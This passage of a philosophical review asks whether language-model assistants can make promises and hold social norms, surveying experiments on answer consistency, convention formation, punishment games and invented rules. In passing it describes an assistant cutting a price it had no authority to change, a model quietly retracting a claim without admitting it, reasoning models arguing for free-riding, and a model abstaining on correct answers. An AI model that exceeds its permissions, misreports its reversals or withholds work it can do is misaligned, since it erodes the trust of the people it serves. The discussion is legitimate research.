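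Even without a challenge, every model was more likely to repeat an answer it saw earlier in the conversation than to give that answer afresh. On moral stories where a model sometimes gave a minority answer, planting that answer cut the model's rate of changing to about half the rate expected from fresh answers. Adding an argument cut it to less than two fifths. So a model's earlier words affect what it says later, but Huang and Zhang planted these words themselves. A person who found a promise in her handwriting that she didn't remember making would want to know where it came from before she kept it.

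A model's stated confidence is another self-description that we can check. Tran reports an experiment by Kumaran in which models answered a question, said how confident they were, and later chose whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. Their stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. This is mildly encouraging evidence that models act as they say they will, but it gives users less help in deciding what to believe. In Tran's own experiment, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when its accuracy stayed the same. When he allowed it to abstain, it did so on 94 per cent of its persistent errors but also on 62 per cent of the answers it had been getting right.

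Muhammad found Claude's answer inadequate when they discussed whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude preferred regulation, partly because such companions could give "genuine comfort". When Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found them harmful, Claude agreed that this conflicted with what it had said, but it never said that its claim about comfort was false. He thought Claude had withdrawn that claim without admitting that it had.

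A simpler explanation is that only *supposing* a study found something doesn't require anyone to give up a belief, and "if the data showed" is a sensible reply to a supposition. A better test would have been to give Claude a real study, or one it had reason to think was real, and see whether it used the claim about comfort again later. Muhammad concedes that people often gloss over their reversals with vague talk about nuance.

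### From words to actions

All these experiments test only what models say next. A model may repeat "I will hold it until six" whenever anyone challenges it, and still give the room to someone else at five. Also, a challenge that gives a model reason to reconsider a claim may give it no reason to reconsider a promise. If a stranger says he doubts that Room 12 is free, the assistant has some reason to check. If he says he doubts that the assistant should keep the room for the first guest, his opinion is irrelevant, because only she can release the assistant from its promise.

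To test the promise, an experimenter has to let the assistant control the bookings and see what it does when keeping the room has a disadvantage. Whether an assistant stays within limits can also be tested by what it does. If the hotel lets its assistant book rooms but not change their prices, and the assistant cuts the price of Room 14 to tempt a second guest away from Room 12, it has ignored a limit that others set, which isn't the same as breaking a promise. A clerk who opens the hotel safe without permission has done wrong even if she never said she wouldn't. But a hotel can't safely let its assistant make promises unless it can rely on the assistant to stay within its authority.

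An assistant could score high on such a test even if its promises had little effect on what it did. Suppose Room 12 stays free until six on 160 of the 200 simulated afternoons. The engineers then delete the noon message, in which the assistant made its promise, and run the same afternoons again. The room stays free on 158 of them. The promise made almost no difference, and the room mostly stayed free because few people wanted it. Huang and Zhang deleted a challenge to measure how much it changed a model's answers, and deleting a promise would similarly measure how much it changes what the assistant does.

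### Is robustness necessary, or sufficient?

People break promises, so failing to hold the room doesn't show that no promise was made. Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal gets this wrong, because it implies that an agent that drops such a goal without a reason never had it. A swindler who takes deposits for rooms he doesn't own will keep none of his promises, but he still owes each victim a room or a refund. An agent can therefore be committed however low it scores on our measure.

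Promising does seem to require another kind of robustness. A speaker can break a promise and still have made it, but something about how she acts, or how she deals with having failed to act, has to depend on what she said. The swindler's behaviour depends on his promise in many ways, even though he doesn't keep it. He leaves town before six because he knows what he promised, and if a guest tells him that she is coming early, he thinks of an excuse. Now imagine an assistant whose promise makes no difference to anything it does afterwards. It lets the room at five, tells the first guest at half past five that Room 12 is waiting for her, and can't connect her complaint at six with what it wrote at noon. It would be hard to say what it had meant by "I will hold it". Sellars made a similar point about speakers who contradict themselves, and it would apply to promises too.

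This requires more of the speaker than of the debtor. The hotel would still owe the guest a room if its assistant were this confused, because the hotel had let the assistant write to her.

A perfect score isn't sufficient either, because a database lock can keep Room 12 free on every simulated afternoon without having promised anything. We could add harder tests that the lock would fail, such as asking the assistant for reasons, offering it money, telling it that it no longer has to hold the room and then denying having said so, or flooding the room to see whether it warns the guest. An assistant that passed all of these would have many of the abilities that Brandom looks for in a speaker. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for beliefs, desires and intentions by examining a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. A high score would be evidence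 about the dispositions. If the model also had suitable representations, we might conclude that the assistant intended to hold the room, though it could intend this without having an obligation to the guest.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, would deny that behaviour could settle even whether a system is an agent. On their view, an autonomous agent must produce itself through its own activity, be a lasting source of its interaction with its surroundings, and generate its own norms or goals. They argue that language models fail the first and third conditions outright and meet the second only in part. They also object that a model's activity doesn't directly affect the model. That is true of the network, whose weights don't change as it writes, but much less true of a conversation, where everything the assistant writes becomes part of what it responds to next. So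 it matters here too whether we treat the network or the conversation as the speaker, although a conversation doesn't produce or maintain itself as a living thing does.

Their condition about norms is harder to assess. A hotel clerk learned from other people that she should keep promises, and she may hold rooms only because the manager told her to. If either of these facts disqualified the assistant, it would disqualify her too. But she can also hold herself to the rule when nobody else will, for example by keeping a room when the guest has forgotten about it and the manager would never find out. An experimenter could test an assistant in the same situation. If it kept the room, a critic could say that its developers had trained it to behave well when unobserved, and a defender could answer that good parents try to do the same with their children. More simulations wouldn't resolve that disagreement,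 because both sides already agree on what the assistant would do.

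## Norms and expectations in groups of language models

A norm belongs to a group, so we could learn little about norms from a single assistant, even one that kept every promise. Suppose thirty hotels in one town let their assistants trade rooms with each other. After a month, every assistant ends its holds on rooms at six o'clock, and none sells a held room to a higher bidder. The assistants may have come to expect this of one another, or they may all behave alike without any such expectation.

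### Norms, conventions and habits

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), defines a social norm by what people expect and prefer. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it there, on two conditions:

- They believe that enough of the others follow it. This is an empirical expectation.
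- They believe that enough of the others think they ought to follow it. This is a normative expectation. (Some people also need to believe that the others may punish them.)

Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, describe a normative expectation as a second-order belief. This differs slightly from the guest's normative expectation when she holds the hotel to its word. In Bicchieri's sense, it is the clerk who has the normative expectation, if he believes that the guest thinks he ought to keep the room for her. A swindler can have the same belief without holding anyone to anything.

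In the town of thirty hotels, ending holds at six would be a convention, because each hotel mainly wants to use the same hour as the others, and seven would do just as well. Keeping a hold when somebody offers twice the price is different, because each hotel would gain by selling the room to the higher bidder. Bicchieri calls this a mixed-motive game, in which interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating, and she lists promise-keeping among the norms that can solve such games. If all the hotels also dim their lobby lights at midnight to save electricity, that is only a shared habit, because each would do it whatever the others did.

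A record of what the assistants do would look the same in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, we have to vary what an assistant believes about the others and see whether its behavior changes.

### Agreeing on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether models could arrive at a convention without anyone imposing it. Each population had 24 agents, all running on the same model. In each interaction, a program picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. An agent could see its last five interactions, including what its partners had chosen, but its instructions didn't mention a population.

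The models were Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With each model, the whole population came to use a single letter. This also happened in runs with 200 agents and in other runs with 26 letters to choose from.

Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference. With no memory, Llama 3.1 chose M over Q in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By its third interaction, it chose M about 56 per cent of the time. The bias came from how it responded to failure, so testing one agent alone would have missed it. After two failures, the second with a partner who chose M, it chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) adds that interaction can override a model's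 own preference, and that the effect doesn't grow steadily with group size.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the losing letter. The share of these agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in 48) with Llama 3 to 67 per cent with Llama 2. Experiments with people have put the threshold at about 25 per cent.

These populations settled on a shared pattern in a coordination game, and their agents relied on a record of what others had done. That is roughly the empirical half of Bicchieri's definition, but the experiment didn't test the normative half. The game's rules imposed the 50-point loss, and an agent had no way to object to its partner's choice. When a stubborn agent used the wrong letter, the others could only use this as information about which letter to try next.

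### Do the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models' training text may have described such experiments. They showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked what the set-up resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful move as the best strategy, and many predicted that the players would converge. The agents may therefore have been reproducing a known result from their training text.

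The *Reply* by Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025) argues that an agent can't work out which letter will win just from knowing the game, and that an agent following a script would stick to the established letter when a minority challenged it. This is a good answer where conventions are concerned. Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention that economics students are more likely than other people to reach equilibrium in coordination games, and nobody concludes that the students aren't coordinating.

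But the *Reply* also reveals a weakness in the original result. When the experimenters asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a population, every model said one player. The models' expectations seem to have been about what a single partner would do next, whereas Bicchieri's empirical expectation is about a group.

The objection is more serious for games with a famous human result that models could copy. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Flint Ashery and colleagues report that in informal tests in early 2024, most models gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices in this game.

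### Paying to punish

An agent that gives up something of its own to punish a deviation may be treating the deviation as wrong, not just unexpected. The clearest cases involve a third party who hasn't suffered from the deviation. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) gave five models 60 trials in which one player divided 30 dollars with another. The model could accept the division and collect 10 dollars, or reject it at a cost to itself. Several models rejected unfair divisions about as often as people did. *Outraged AI* (2025) used a similar game, in which punishing meant losing up to nine points, and concluded that models put emotion before their own losses when they enforce fairness.

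An agent that punishes others may be protecting its reputation. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) compared simulated agents that punished in public with others that punished in private, and found that the rate of punishment was 16 percentage points lower in private. It attributes the difference to concern for reputation, and the punishment that remained when nobody was watching to other motives. But the games the agents played closely follow well-known experiments on people, so a model could punish unfair divisions because its training data describes people doing so.

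In public goods games, models look much less like people. In a typical version, each of four players has 10 tokens and decides how many to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally, so a player gets back only 0.4 tokens for each one she contributes. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 16 tokens, but a player who contributes nothing while the others contribute everything ends up with 22.

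In such games, people cooperate more when they can pay to punish one another. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the option to punish raises people's final-round contributions by about twelve tokens, but slightly lowered contributions among the models tested. The models didn't retaliate either. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and +0.12. So these models weren't simply copying the human result, but there is also little sign that they took punishment as a demand to contribute more.

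In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents chose each round whether to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports that conventional models in this experiment contributed 69 to 94 per cent of what they could, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 series, which reason at length before answering, contributed 27 to 63 per cent and argued explicitly for letting others contribute. The o1 and o3 models may still have known what the others expected, since people also free-ride when they know that others disapprove.

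Punishment is even weaker evidence when the experimenter has asked for it. The agents in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) reliably punished agents that failed to cooperate and agents that failed to punish, because their assigned strategies required it. When the experimenters let the model set the size of the penalties, it seems to have set them too low, and the uncooperative agents took over by the second round of the simulation.

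### Asking agents what is acceptable

In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) measured the two kinds of expectation separately. Twelve agents played the public goods game for 20 rounds in groups of four. After each round, every agent privately reported what contribution it thought was typical and what it thought was socially acceptable. The agents could also rate one another from −1 to 1, and in some versions those with poor ratings found it harder to join groups and could be excluded altogether.

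Just asking these questions raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens, depending on the model. The agents also came to agree, more about what was typical than about what was acceptable. When they could talk before contributing, the standard deviation of their reports fell from 0.85 to 0.10 for typical contributions and from 1.01 to 0.32 for acceptable ones.

An agent's view of what was acceptable also predicted its next contribution. For each token by which its contribution differed from the amount it considered acceptable, it moved about 0.21 tokens towards that amount in the following round. The figure for the typical amount was 0.17. However, the acceptable amount had almost no effect on GPT-4o mini.

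The instructions explain much of what looks like a norm here. They said that agents might adjust to "what seems to be expected in the group", and they included each agent's own reports from the previous round. An agent that moved towards the amount it had called acceptable may only have been following these instructions. The ratings are also hard to interpret. Low contributors did get worse ratings, but raters gave up nothing to give them, and an agent can avoid a bad partner because it predicts a loss, without blaming anyone.

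Muralidharan and colleagues acknowledge that the reports aren't direct evidence of what the models represent internally. They also asked each agent only what it found acceptable, but Bicchieri's definition requires a belief about what the others think.

### Rules nobody has read about

Barrie and Törnberg suggested testing models on an entirely new game. Two experiments from 2026 come close, because they use invented rules that a group enforces. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a new agent among scripted agents in a simulated café, shop or similar setting. The group had one of 50 arbitrary rules, such as queueing in a zigzag or leaving by a particular door. If an agent broke the rule, a red X appeared on it for everyone to see. The newcomer had 200 steps to work out the rule and was then tested in new situations.

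The best model finished its task without breaking the rule in 55.3 per cent of the tests. Models sometimes changed their behaviour after receiving an X themselves, but they learned little from seeing others receive one. A person who took the X to mean "we don't do that here" would learn from both. The models' behaviour is closer to that of someone who only notices what costs her points. (Even she would do well to watch the others, though, so the models may just have been bad at working out the rule.)

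In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer agent had to answer difficult exam questions, and two other agents would share their answers only if its messages followed an invented rule, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". Otherwise they wrote "No response." Newcomers that could only look back at earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even with help from a powerful model. A separate component that inferred the rule and edited the newcomer's messages helped, but how much depended on the model and the kind of rule.

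The experimenters then gave the established agents some quirks that those agents didn't enforce, and the models failed to distinguish these shared habits from norms. In one case, the only rule was to include a certain symbol, but the established agents also used a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer's component inferred that every message must include all four. Agents went on copying such quirks even when the experimenters penalised them for it. Wynn and colleagues note that children also copy unnecessary actions, but do so because they take the actions to be norms, and do it less when there is another explanation for the actions or a downside to copying them.

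These experiments largely answer the objection about training text, since no model could have read that a café requires a zigzag queue. Models have certainly read that groups enforce arbitrary rules, but people also know this when they start a new job.

### Surprise and blame

No study described here shows a normative expectation, either in Bicchieri's sense or in the sense of holding somebody to a rule. The models that paid to punish others were playing games with well-known human results, and those that faced invented rules had no way to punish anyone. Li and colleagues describe normative competence as including a change in whom an agent sanctions, but the newcomer in their study could only move or wait.

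An experiment could combine the two. Suppose a booking assistant learns from watching the town's other assistants that they never offer a held room to anyone whose surname begins with K, and that they punish any assistant that does. It also learns that they always list rooms in descending order, although nobody enforces this. One assistant then offers a held room to a guest whose surname begins with K, and another lists its rooms in ascending order. Both are equally surprising. Suppose the booking assistant secretly gives up part of its commission to punish the first but leaves the second alone, although it has no instructions to punish anyone and no prospect of dealing with either again. It would be hard to explain this as prediction, concern for reputation or a repetition of something it had read.

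The experimenters could also test how the assistant responds to criticism. In some runs, it would break the rule by mistake and another assistant would complain. In others, it would get the same complaint after doing nothing wrong. An assistant that only wanted to avoid complaints would change its behaviour in both cases. One that treated the rule as a standard should admit the real breach and dispute the false complaint, and it should be able to say which guest's surname began with K.
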